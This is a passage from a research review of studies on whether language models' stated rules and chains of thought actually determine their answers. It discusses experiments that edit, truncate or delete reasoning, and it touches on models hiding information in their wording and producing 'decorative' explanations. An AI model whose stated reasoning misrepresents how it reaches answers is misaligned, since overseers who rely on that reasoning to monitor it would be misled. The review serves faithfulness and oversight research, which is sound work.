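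In almost every comparison, the models gave the right answer more often than they stated the right rule. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right answer 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79% on lists of three numbers, and 22% and 65% on lists of five. The prompts for the rule and the answer used the same examples, so on lists of five numbers Claude 3.5 gave the right answer but the wrong rule for at least 43% of the questions (65 minus 22).

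Trouble with arithmetic can't explain this gap. Li and colleagues kept the numbers small, and in a pilot test most models got nearly 100% of the bare calculations right. In any case, arithmetic errors would lower the score for answers, which was the higher of the two.

More importantly, a rule has to be right for every list, while an answer has to be right for only one. Li and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by corrupting one of three examples. GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to 13% for rules and from 66% to 15% for answers, so the answers did depend on the examples. The two tasks may still differ in difficulty, because a partly wrong rule gives many right answers.

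The same problem affects their next experiment. They added examples one at a time and recorded when a model first answered a fixed question correctly and when it first stated the right rule. They argue that if the answer comes from the rule, the model should state the right rule no later than it first answers correctly. In the vast majority of 100 cases, the model answered correctly before it stated the right rule.

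But a model can give the right answer before it states the right rule, even if it uses its stated rule the whole time. In the opening list task, suppose the question is [3,8,4]. After one example, [2,5,9] with output 2, a model might state "take the smallest item", apply it and answer 3. The answer is right because 3 is also the first item. The model won't correct its rule until two examples later, when it sees [6,3,7] with output 6.

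MIRAGE therefore shows that many right answers came without a correct stated rule. Those answers could still have come from the incorrect rules the model stated. Testing this would require applying each stated rule to the question and comparing the result with the model's answer, but Li and colleagues scored the rules only for correctness. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model uses the right rule without being able to put it into words.

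Another MIRAGE result is stronger evidence for this view. When GPT-4o answered list questions directly, it got 76% right. When it had to state a rule first and then apply it, it got 56% right, although its rules were correct equally often in both conditions (46%). If GPT-4o had answered directly by applying the rule it would have stated, stating the rule first should not have lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

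The view that a stated rule is one sample from many can also explain this loss. A model that averages over several rules loses information when it has to commit to one. On either account, the rule GPT-4o states does not fully describe how it reaches its direct answers.

### Answering from the nearest example

Li and colleagues propose that models often use neighbor-based reasoning, which means answering from the examples most similar to the new case. For example, the rule might turn [A,B,C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. One example is [3,3,7], with output [10,10,7], and the new list is [3,4,7].

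A model could start from the output [10,10,7] and notice that the second input number has gone up by one. It could then raise the first two output numbers by one and leave the third alone. (Li and colleagues don't say how a model adjusts its neighbor's output, so this is only one simple possibility.) Here is what that shortcut gives for a near list and a far one:

| New list | Change in the second number | Shortcut's answer | Right answer |
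|---|---|---|---|
| [3,4,7] | up 1 | [11,11,7] | [11,11,7] |
| [8,1,2] | down 2 | [8,8,7] | [3,3,2] |

The shortcut ignores the last input number, so it works only when that number is 7. A list close to the example is more likely to end in 7 than a distant one.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues measured the distance between an example x and a new list t by the largest difference in any position:

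d(x, t) = max |xₖ − tₖ|

The distance from [3,3,7] is 1 for [3,4,7] and 5 for [8,1,2]. They then controlled how close the examples were to the question. With five examples and lists of five numbers, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Examples shown | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 66% |
| Within 1 of the new list in every position | 84% |
| Within 1 in some positions but not all | 69% |
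| Not within 1 in any position | 49% |

When Li and colleagues changed the number of examples or the form of the task, close examples still gave the best results and distant ones the worst. They then took questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and tried other lists with the same examples. When the examples were close to the original question, GPT-4o correctly answered over 90% of the lists within a distance of 1. Over the full range of lists, its accuracy could fall to around half.

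Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4's direct answers generally lost more accuracy than the programs made from its rules when the lists were longer and the grids larger than those in the examples.

We would expect this pattern from a model that relies on neighboring examples, but also from a model that follows a wrong rule. The shortcut always gives [B+7, B+7, 7], so it makes the same predictions as the rule "add seven to the second number, write the result twice, then write seven". A model that stated and followed this rule would be faithful, but it would answer correctly near the example and incorrectly far from it, and it would score zero for its rule.

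Similar examples clearly helped GPT-4o, but it also seems to have combined information from several examples rather than just adjusting its nearest neighbor. It still got 49% right when no example was close in any position. Corrupting one of three examples at random spoiled more than three quarters of its right answers, when it should have spoiled only about a third if GPT-4o had used just the nearest example.

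### A function GPT-4 could find and apply but didn't use

*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) compared three ways of giving a model a task: examples alone, examples with a hypothesis the model had written, and examples with the true rule. In the second, the model proposed five hypotheses and a scoring method picked one.

They used three domains. In the first, the model had to work out a linear function. For instance, if 9 gives 167 and 4 gives 67, the function is 20x − 13 and 15 gives 287. In the second, invented words stood for colors or for instructions to repeat a color. The third was translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online.

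| Domain | Accuracy of the models' own hypotheses | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | Close to the truth for GPT-4 Turbo, much less so for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly unrelated to it for Llama 2 | Large improvement |
| Invented color words | For GPT-4 Turbo, 68% to 92% on color words and 6% to 23% on "repeat" words, depending on the word and scoring method | Smaller improvement |
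| Kalamang | 4 or 5 of 18 grammar features for the GPT models, and 10% to 20% of words for most models | Usually no improvement |

The linear functions give the best evidence for separate processes. GPT-4 Turbo got only 30% of the answers right from the examples alone but 96% with the true function in the prompt, so it had little trouble with the arithmetic. The functions selected from its own proposals were correct so consistently that Liu, Neubig and Andreas couldn't calculate a correlation between correct functions and correct answers.

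GPT-4 Turbo could find the function when asked and apply it when given it, but most of its direct answers were wrong. Those wrong answers did not come from successfully applying the function the model would have stated. The objection that the model slipped while applying the function doesn't explain them, because it rarely slipped when it was given the function.

A likely explanation is that a model answering directly has no room to write out intermediate steps. Finding 20x − 13 from two examples requires subtracting, dividing and subtracting again, all before applying the function to the new number. A model that has to write the function can finish those steps before it applies the function. If we asked a model for the rule after it had answered directly, it might work out the function for the first time and present it as an explanation of its answer.

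For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose functions were less reliable, Liu, Neubig and Andreas could compare the two abilities question by question. The correlation between stating the right function and answering correctly from the examples was 0.0013. With the color words it was usually low, and sometimes negative. In Kalamang it was small but positive, at 0.17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the GPT-4 Turbo result could easily be due to chance.

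On the color words, GPT-4 Turbo did better with its own hypotheses than with the true grammar, even though its own were usually wrong about the "repeat" words. If it had simply followed the rules it was given, the true grammar should have helped more. The examples were still in the prompt, and one of them showed that "lug bluf" means "blue blue", so GPT-4 Turbo could have taken the meaning of "bluf" from there and ignored its own rule. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may explain part of the difference.

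### Where the stated rule comes from

If a stated rule reports what a model has inferred from the examples, changing the examples should change the rule. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, found that changing them sometimes makes surprisingly little difference. The "prior" in the title is what a model already expects about a task from its training.

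Liu, Yu and He used five classification tasks, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote hypotheses about what distinguishes the two classes, either from a task description and 30 labeled examples or from the description alone. They then measured how well the model could classify new cases using each hypothesis. The best hypotheses averaged 68.56% accuracy when written with the examples and 68.62% when written without them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

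Even swapping the labels, so that the examples presented fake reviews as genuine, mostly changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, but accuracy on the hotel reviews dropped by about 4.5 points. In a smaller test, GPT-4o had to describe positive sentiment from six examples and list the ones that supported its description. When five of the six were actually negative, it tended to cite only the positive one.

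If a model's hypothesis would have been just as good without the examples, it is weak evidence of what the model learned from them. But this doesn't show that the hypothesis and the model's direct answers have different sources, because the same prior knowledge could shape both. Liu, Yu and He didn't compare the hypotheses with the direct answers. They also note that models depend much more on the examples in symbolic tasks, where they have little relevant background knowledge and couldn't, for example, guess the meaning of "bluf".

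In symbolic tasks, the stated rule can depend on irrelevant details of the examples. When Qiu and colleagues kept the MiniSCAN grammar the same but replaced the color names in the outputs with invented words, the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved with a single unrevised hypothesis fell from 46% to 38%. A learner that had grasped the abstract pattern should do equally well whether "dax" stands for RED or for "zup".

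They also changed one or two numbers in the outputs of some List Functions examples. With one bad example in eight, the share of tasks that Claude 2 solved fell from 36% to 13%. GPT-4's score also fell substantially when it revised its rules, but only from 42% to 39% when it used a single unrevised hypothesis. The revision loop may be part of the reason, since it makes GPT-4 revise even the right rule when an example is bad.

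People also did worse when given bad examples. Qiu and colleagues had judges compare rules written by GPT-4 and by people on how well they fit the examples. Without a warning about errors, bad examples reduced the share of rules rated at least as good as the alternative by 58% for GPT-4 and 39% for people. With a warning, the drops were 31% and 34%, so GPT-4 was no longer affected more than people.

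When the examples had no errors, GPT-4's rules for lists were about as clear as people's. On the small grids, judges clearly preferred the human rules. In one puzzle, yellow blocks fall and complete a row, which then disappears. One person wrote "Drop the object" and explained what happens to a full row, while GPT-4 wrote a series of conditions about which cells contain a 4, a 1 or a 0.

Hints about ideas such as mirroring and falling objects made some of the rules GPT-4 stated for grid tasks sound more human, but it solved 14.6% of the tasks with or without the hints. So a more natural explanation is not a sign that the model has found a better rule.

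### Reasoning models

Nearly all these experiments used models that answered immediately or after brief reasoning. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives them room to find a rule and apply it. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers and the functions it could state might therefore shrink or disappear in these models.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Qiu and colleagues' rule-application test, MIRAGE or *An Incomplete Loop* on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Li and colleagues wanted to include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but couldn't because access was limited.

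*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer hidden rules in four games. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always help a model find a rule, but the experiment didn't compare the rules models stated with the answers they gave, and much stronger models have since appeared.

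*MatheMagic* (2025) had models infer a hidden rule from examples and answer new mathematics questions. GPT-5 got 73% right with 8 examples and 87% with 512. More examples narrow down the possible rules, but they also make it more likely that some closely resemble the new question, so the improvement could come from inferring the rule or from relying on similar examples.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of neighbor-based reasoning. It uses prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. Of 17 models, about a third favored the copied answer, a few favored neither, and the rest favored the answer that followed the rule. The models that followed the rule were also more accurate. This shows that not all language models learn from examples by copying, although the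 models in this test weren't asked to state a rule.

Training can also change how much a model relies on its examples. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to infer rules. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's accuracy roughly doubled and its written reasoning repeated the examples about half as often. This reasoning may not show everything the model did.

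In one case from the same paper, a comparison method required the model to write its rule before it saw the new question. The model's answer matched its rule, but the rule retold the third example and led to the same wrong answer, "Yes".

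## Does the answer change when the stated hypothesis is changed?

A model's answer can match its stated rule for several reasons, and we can't tell which one applies by counting matches. A more direct test is to leave the input alone, change the rule the model stated, and ask for the answer again. The answer should change to match the new rule if it came from the rule, and stay the same if it came straight from the examples.

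Researchers have mostly run such tests on chains of thought and filled-in forms, and rarely on rules that a model has inferred from examples. The results therefore apply only partly to those rules.

### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with a model's written reasoning in four ways:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer at once.
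- *Adding mistakes* puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning of the reasoning and lets the model finish it.
- *Filler tokens* replace the reasoning with rows of dots.

The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Cutting the reasoning short changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three sets, two of them grade-school science questions, but more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. Giving the model dots in place of reasoning didn't improve its accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which counts against the idea that the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words.

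These are old results from an old model, but the study introduced the method that later studies use. One of the algebra problems illustrates a weakness in the results. In a population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly concluded that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model then calculated 6%, found that this was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

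The edit affected the answer, but none of the choices correctly followed from the edit, so we can't tell whether the model followed the edited reasoning correctly. Counting changed answers shows that the text has some influence, but not that the answer depends on it in the way a reader would expect.

How much the reasoning influences the answer also varies with the form of the reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), two models that answer questions about sound recordings depended strongly on their reasoning, and their answers changed when it was cut short, corrupted or replaced with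 meaningless text.

### Edits with only one right consequence

Somov and colleagues avoided this weakness by choosing tasks in which the model's intermediate work fixes the answer. They used four benchmarks:

- In RiceChem, the model marks items on a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the student's grade is the number of true items.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
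- In TabFact, it writes a formal query that checks a statement against a table.
- In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python function line by line and then gives the output.

For example, one function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given 3, the model writes y = 4 in its trace and answers 8. If Somov and colleagues change the trace to y = 7, the answer should become 14.

This is a *counterfactual* edit, which introduces an error into correct work. They also made *corrections*, which replace incorrect work with the correct version. In both cases, they placed the edited work at the start of the model's reply, so the model had to add only the answer. The original input remained in its context.

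They then measured *self-consistency*, the share of cases in which the model's original answer matches its original work, and *strong faithfulness*, the share in which the answer matches the work both before and after the edit.

Suppose the original answer matches the original work in 80 of 100 cases. Self-consistency is then 80%. If the new answer matches the edited work in 60 of those 80 cases, strong faithfulness is 60%, and the gap between the two measures is 20 percentage points. If the new answer matches the edited work in 10 of the other 20 cases, those 10 don't count toward strong faithfulness, because the original answer didn't match the original work.

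One of the printed examples seems to belong to that last group. Qwen-3 8B marked four rubric items as true but gave a grade of 6. After a correction left two items true, it gave a grade of 2. (Somov and colleagues write that the original rubric supports a 6, but it contains only four true items.)

They tested 12 open models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks. Averaging their results across all 12 models gives 18 points on RiceChem and 24 each on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. The gap on TabFact was only 7 points, but self-consistency there averaged just 29%, which left little room for a larger gap.

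The Qwen-3 models show how much the task matters:

| Parameters | Rubrics: self-consistency | Rubrics: strong faithfulness | Code traces: self-consistency | Code traces: strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 92% | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| 8 billion | 63% | 52% | 55% | 30% |
| 14 billion | 82% | 67% | 54% | 22% |
| 32 billion | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
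| 235 billion | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

On code traces, the largest model had the highest self-consistency, at 74%, but its strong faithfulness was only 16%. Judged only by whether its answers matched its traces, it would have seemed the most trustworthy of the six. On rubrics, the same model kept most of its consistency after the edits, so its failure on code traces was not a general inability to follow edited work.

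### Handing over the last step

A model may ignore an edit, or it may try to follow the edit and make a mistake. To tell these cases apart, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that performs the last step. For example, instead of adding up the rubric itself, the model passes the list of true and false items to the tool, which returns the grade.

The gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Some small models still had trouble writing a correct tool call, and one of them kept a gap of 26 points on RiceChem.

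Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap arose largely because the models had failed to carry out the last step. For code traces, however, they conclude that capable models had been ignoring the trace and working out the output from the code. Results with the tool can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model only has to copy the edited work into the tool call. It no longer has to do the calculation, and it can no longer answer directly from the input.

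With the tool, average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC, from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and barely changed on RiceChem. If the models had only been making mistakes in the last step, accuracy should have risen, because the tool makes none. Badly formed tool calls may explain some of the drop. But we would also expect a drop if the models had often been getting right answers from the input despite errors in their written work.

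Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have edited the work and to trust it over the original input. The strongest version called the work "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They describe the benefits as limited, which is fair for the smaller models but understates the effect on some larger ones. On AVeriTeC, strong faithfulness rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama-3.1 70B. On code traces, the instructions made almost no difference, even for the largest model.

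With the strongest instructions, the largest Qwen model's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell to zero. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would do better, so the scoring program probably couldn't read the model's replies. Formatting problems like this may also affect some of the other low scores.

Preference training worked better. Somov and colleagues trained two models to prefer answers that followed the edited work over answers that ignored it. Qwen-3 8B's strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 73% on rubrics and from 30% to 37% on code traces. On AVeriTeC, its strong faithfulness fell slightly, from 31% to 29%, even though its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%. Training can evidently make a model's answers match its written work more often without making them depend on it more.

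### From filled-in forms to induced rules

Rubrics, queries and code traces differ from induced rules. A model fills in a rubric by reading one student's answer, whereas it infers a rule from several examples and then has to apply it to a new input. The size of the gap on rubrics is therefore weak evidence of its size for rules. Still, an answer can match the model's written work without depending on it whenever the model can also reach the answer from the input. This applies to a model that states a rule with the examples still in view, because it can work from the examples directly instead of using the rule.

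Wang and colleagues ran the closest test on induced rules. In their main experiments GPT-4 turned rules into programs, but they also had it state a hypothesis about an ARC puzzle and then write the output grid directly. It solved 19% of the puzzles with its own hypotheses, 19% with hypotheses written by people, and 17% with no hypothesis.

The human hypotheses were better than GPT-4's, since programs based on them solved more of the puzzles. If GPT-4 had been following the stated hypothesis and could carry it out, it should have gotten more grids right with the human hypotheses.

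The model may have been unable to carry out the rules. Writing a large grid cell by cell is hard, and Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often misapplied even its own rules. But a supplied rule can change a model's answers when the model can apply it, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the linear functions that Liu, Neubig and Andreas gave it.

GPT-4 may also have solved different puzzles with each set of hypotheses, or produced different wrong grids, even though it scored 19% both times. To find out, we would have to compare each grid with the one its hypothesis implies. The result is good evidence that better hypotheses didn't help GPT-4 on these puzzles, but weak evidence that it ignored them.

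### When a model can do without the step

Lanham and colleagues noticed that the model depended most on its reasoning in the two sets of questions it was worst at answering directly. They suggested that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't solve the problem otherwise. But on one of those sets, a collection of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model doesn't necessarily rely on reasoning most where it helps most.

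The Qwen results on code traces fit this suggestion. As the models grew from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 26% to 71%, and the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness widened from 13 to 58 points. A model that can run the code without the trace needs it less. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1 70B was more accurate than Qwen-3 4B (48% against 41%) and still had a smaller gap (17 points against 32).

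Asking a model the same questions in different languages is a more careful way to test the idea. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, reasoned that a model trained on little text in a language will recall facts less well when answering in that language, so it should rely more on its written reasoning. This difference between languages shouldn't appear on mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language.

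They gave four open models up to 1,347 multiple-choice questions in each of eight languages, from English to Yoruba. In one test, another model replaced a single word of the reasoning with its opposite. Resck and colleagues then measured the drop in the probability of the original answer:

log z − log z′

Here z is the probability before the edit and z′ is the probability after it. For example, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. They counted an answer as affected if the result was above 0.01, meaning the probability fell by more than about 1% of its original value.

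On factual questions, the one-word mistake affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. On mathematics and logic questions, it also affected more answers in languages with less text, but by smaller amounts, so average reliance stayed about the same.

Counting actual changes of answer gives a similar contrast. Among factual questions that a model had answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For mathematics and logic, the figures were 73 and 40.

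Models relied more on their written reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a single language, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for confident ones. So when a model is unsure of an answer, we can't infer that it used its written reasoning to reach it.

There are other reasons for caution. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they gave usable replies to 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. The model that made the edits often changed more than one word, especially in languages with less text. When Resck and colleagues kept only the edits that changed a single word, the difference between factual and reasoning questions shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. They say their evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish the mechanism.

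Li and colleagues proposed that a model can answer an inductive task directly by adapting the output of a similar example. This could weaken its reliance on the rule it states, even when the rule is made up and there is no fact to recall. We could test this by editing the stated rule in two conditions, one with examples close to the new case and one with distant examples. If the explanation is right, the edit should change more answers when the examples are distant.

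### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including commercial ones, on up to six tasks. They had each model reason step by step, split the reasoning into sentences, and asked for the answer again with one sentence missing. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also gave the model each sentence on its own, and *sufficiency* is the share of sentences that are enough to get the original answer back. They combined the two into one score:

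necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score is high if every sentence matters and no single sentence is enough. Results for five of the models on film reviews, which they had to classify as positive or negative, and on grade-school mathematics were as follows:

| | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
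| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write "decorative" reasoning, but that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, use the reasoning they write.

A model may have relied on a sentence even if that sentence has a low necessity score. The original question stays in the prompt, so the model can work out the deleted step again. The remaining sentences may also contain the missing result. If we delete "three boxes of four make 12" but keep "12 plus 5 is 17", the answer will stay the same even if the model depended on the first sentence when it wrote the second. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics questions right without written reasoning and 96%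 with it, so the reasoning as a whole mattered a great deal, even though deleting a single sentence hardly ever changed the answer.

Such redundancy can explain a necessity of 0.1% even if there are only two independent routes to the answer. If either route leads to the answer by itself, removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact, and necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore mistaken when they reply that it would take at least 1,000 independent routes.

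The high scores have a different problem. When o4-mini saw a review with one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time, and the review was still in the prompt. Many replies were likely empty or misread by the scoring program. If so, the program would also count many answers as changed when a sentence was missing, which would inflate necessity.

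Basu and Chakraborty found one such error on a task about news topics, where their program had been picking up topic words from the middle of the replies. Correcting the error lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. The measure is so sensitive to how a program reads the replies that the comparison between kinds of training needs an independent check.

### Reasoning that makes the result worse

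Written reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; the published version of *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*) tested whether models could infer hidden rules from records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. In the chess task, a model saw 10 to 12 moves and had to state how each piece moved. Some pieces followed familiar rules, while others followed unfamiliar ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

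Most models stated over 90% of the familiar rules correctly. On the unusual rules, reasoning models generally did worse than models that answered without long reasoning.

Jin and colleagues explain how extra steps can do harm with a simple model of error. Let e be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth. Each step changes it roughly as follows:

new e = (1 − γα) · e + noise

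The number γ measures how strongly the step changes the belief, and α measures how well the step addresses the problem. Suppose the error is 10 and γ is 0.5. If α is 0.8, the error falls to 6 after one step and 3.6 after two, ignoring noise. If the model pursues a misleading question and α is −0.4, the error rises to 12 and then 14.4. Even useful steps add noise, so reasoning can go on too long.

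If reasoning makes a model's answers worse, it must be influencing them. But Jin and colleagues compared different models, such as GPT-4o and a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller models might have done badly with any amount of reasoning. Their attempts to repair the reasoning are better evidence. When they guided how models split up the problem, solved each part and summarized the result, accuracy improved without retraining.

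This shows that the reasoning influences which rule a model states. Jin and colleagues scored only the rules, though, so their result doesn't show whether the stated rule influences the answer to a new case. Li and colleagues' result is more relevant here, because the same model, GPT-4o, got fewer list questions right when it had to state a rule first.

Even if stating a rule lowers accuracy, the rule's content might not be the cause. Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots, which have no content to follow, slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. To show that a rule's content matters, we would have to compare different rules of about the same length.

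### When the examples contradict the edit

All these tests can miss cases where an answer depended on the stated rule, because they assume that an answer that doesn't follow an edited rule didn't depend on the original one. Suppose a model sees the three lists from the opening task, states "take the first item", and uses this rule to get 7 for [7,4,8]. We replace its rule with "take the last item", and it still answers 7. It may have rejected the new rule because it fails on all three examples, and gone back to the original, which fits them. In that case, both answers depended on the original rule.

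The code traces have the same problem. When the trace gives y = 7, the code in the prompt still shows that y should be 4. A careful programmer would trust the code and answer 8, but that answer counts as unfaithful in this test. Somov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the conflict as an inconsistency in the prompt. Qwen-3 32B improved on AVeriTeC when instructed to trust the edited work, which suggests that this explains part of the gap.

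If conflict with the input explained the whole gap, models should follow corrections more readily than counterfactual edits, because a correction agrees with the input. Somov and colleagues found the reverse in most cases. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it. They corrected the model's work only where it was wrong, and a model that misread a student's answer the first time may misread it again, in which case the corrected rubric would conflict with its reading.

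A fairer test would use an edit that the input doesn't contradict. *EDIT* (2026) does this for grading by changing the mark scheme while keeping the student's answer the same. For example, it adds two marks to every level of quality or doubles the marks for each level. Nothing in a student's answer shows how many marks a level should be worth, so the answer can't contradict the change. The measure is the size of the change in the model's grade divided by the size of the correct change. If the grade should rise by 3 marks but rises by 1.5, the result is 0.5. Because the measure ignores direction, a grade that wrongly fell by 3 marks would score a perfect 1. The rule here comes from the examiner rather than the model, but the same kind of edit would work for a rule the model induced.

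In the list task, we could replace "take the first item" with "take the first item if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest". Both rules fit all three examples, but for [4,2,9] the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 2. If the model still answers 4, it can't have rejected the new rule for failing to fit the examples, though it might prefer the simpler rule or misapply the longer one. If its answer changes to 2, the edit to the rule caused the change.

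Even if the answer changed to 2, that wouldn't prove that the model used its original rule to reach 4. It might have reached 4 by adapting a similar example, then followed the new rule because that rule was in its reply. Preference training makes this more likely, since it rewards models for following any edited work in their replies.

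## Can a model state a rule it is known to be using?

Editing a stated rule can't show which rule the model originally used. We could check a stated rule more reliably if we already knew which rule the model was using. Researchers have tried to ensure this by choosing the rule themselves. They train or prompt a model until its answers follow the rule on both ordinary and unusual inputs, then ask it to state the rule.

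Suppose a model returns the first item of short lists, lists of forty numbers, lists of negative numbers and lists of words. It is then probably doing something close to "take the first item". We can check the rule the model states against that, whereas *HERO'S JOURNEY* checks it only against the true rule.

### Rules about five words

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built a dataset called ArticulateRules to test whether models can state the rules they use to classify text. Each input is a string of five words or digits, such as "song rome rain snow paris", and a rule such as "contains the word 'paris'" determines whether its label is True or False. In each of three tasks, the model sees labeled examples. In the first it then labels a new input, in the second it picks the rule from two options, and in the third it states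 the rule in its own words.

Ordinary inputs can't distinguish a rule from similar rules. If the rule is that the input contains the word "paris", a model that looks for the string "paris" anywhere would pass every test until an input contained "parisian". The dataset therefore includes 15 kinds of altered input, which misspell the key word, change its capitalization, move it, or replace it with a synonym. When Sherburn and colleagues tested a model on one kind of alteration, they left that kind out of the examples in the prompt.

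They first gave the models the examples in the prompt, without further training, and looked at the three rules each model followed best:

| | Ordinary inputs | Altered inputs | Picks the rule from two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

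Curie, Babbage and Ada are smaller versions of GPT-3. Sherburn and colleagues finished most of this work by June 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But GPT-3 followed its best rules nearly as well as GPT-4 did, yet it could almost never state them.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a narrow set of examples. Before this training, it labeled over 90% of ordinary inputs correctly on 5 of the 29 rule types. Afterward, it did so on 20. They kept the ten types on which it made no mistakes and trained it on altered inputs as well, until it scored over 90% on both kinds of input for all ten. When they asked this model to state its rule, it got none right in 200 attempts. After they trained it on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten types and above 15% on only one.

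GPT-3 may have learned something narrower than the intended rule in several cases. Sherburn and colleagues repeated the training with one kind of alteration to the inputs left out, then tested the model on that kind. Accuracy stayed above 90% on all ten types of rule when the new inputs contained stray instructions, but on only six when they contained extra spaces and on three when they contained formatting marks. Learning a narrower rule doesn't explain the score of zero, though, because the marking scheme accepted any rule that described the model's behavior well.

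More likely, GPT-3 was bad at stating rules of any kind. It scored only 7% at this before the fine-tuning, which trained it to answer True or False. Its failure shows that it couldn't report its rule, but doesn't show how it labeled the inputs.

GPT-4's success is hard to interpret for a different reason. Sherburn and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behavior on a wide range of inputs, which is a form of output-consistency. They point out that a model might use the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice the second part without testing the made-up word. They therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. The labeled examples were also in the prompt when GPT-4 stated its rule, so it could have inferred a rule from them again, without drawing on whatever process it had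 used to label the inputs.

### A step that the instructions leave out

One way to prevent this is to train the rule into the model and then take the examples away. In the forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Emil Ryd's team fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer four tasks immediately, with no written reasoning:

- *Sorting*: put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
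- *Table lookup*: use two tables to find the color that goes with a pair of Greek letters.
- *Hot Square Capture*: play an invented game on a 4x4 board, where each side has one piece and can capture only when it moves off a "hot" square.
- *Chess puzzles*: give the first move of the solution.

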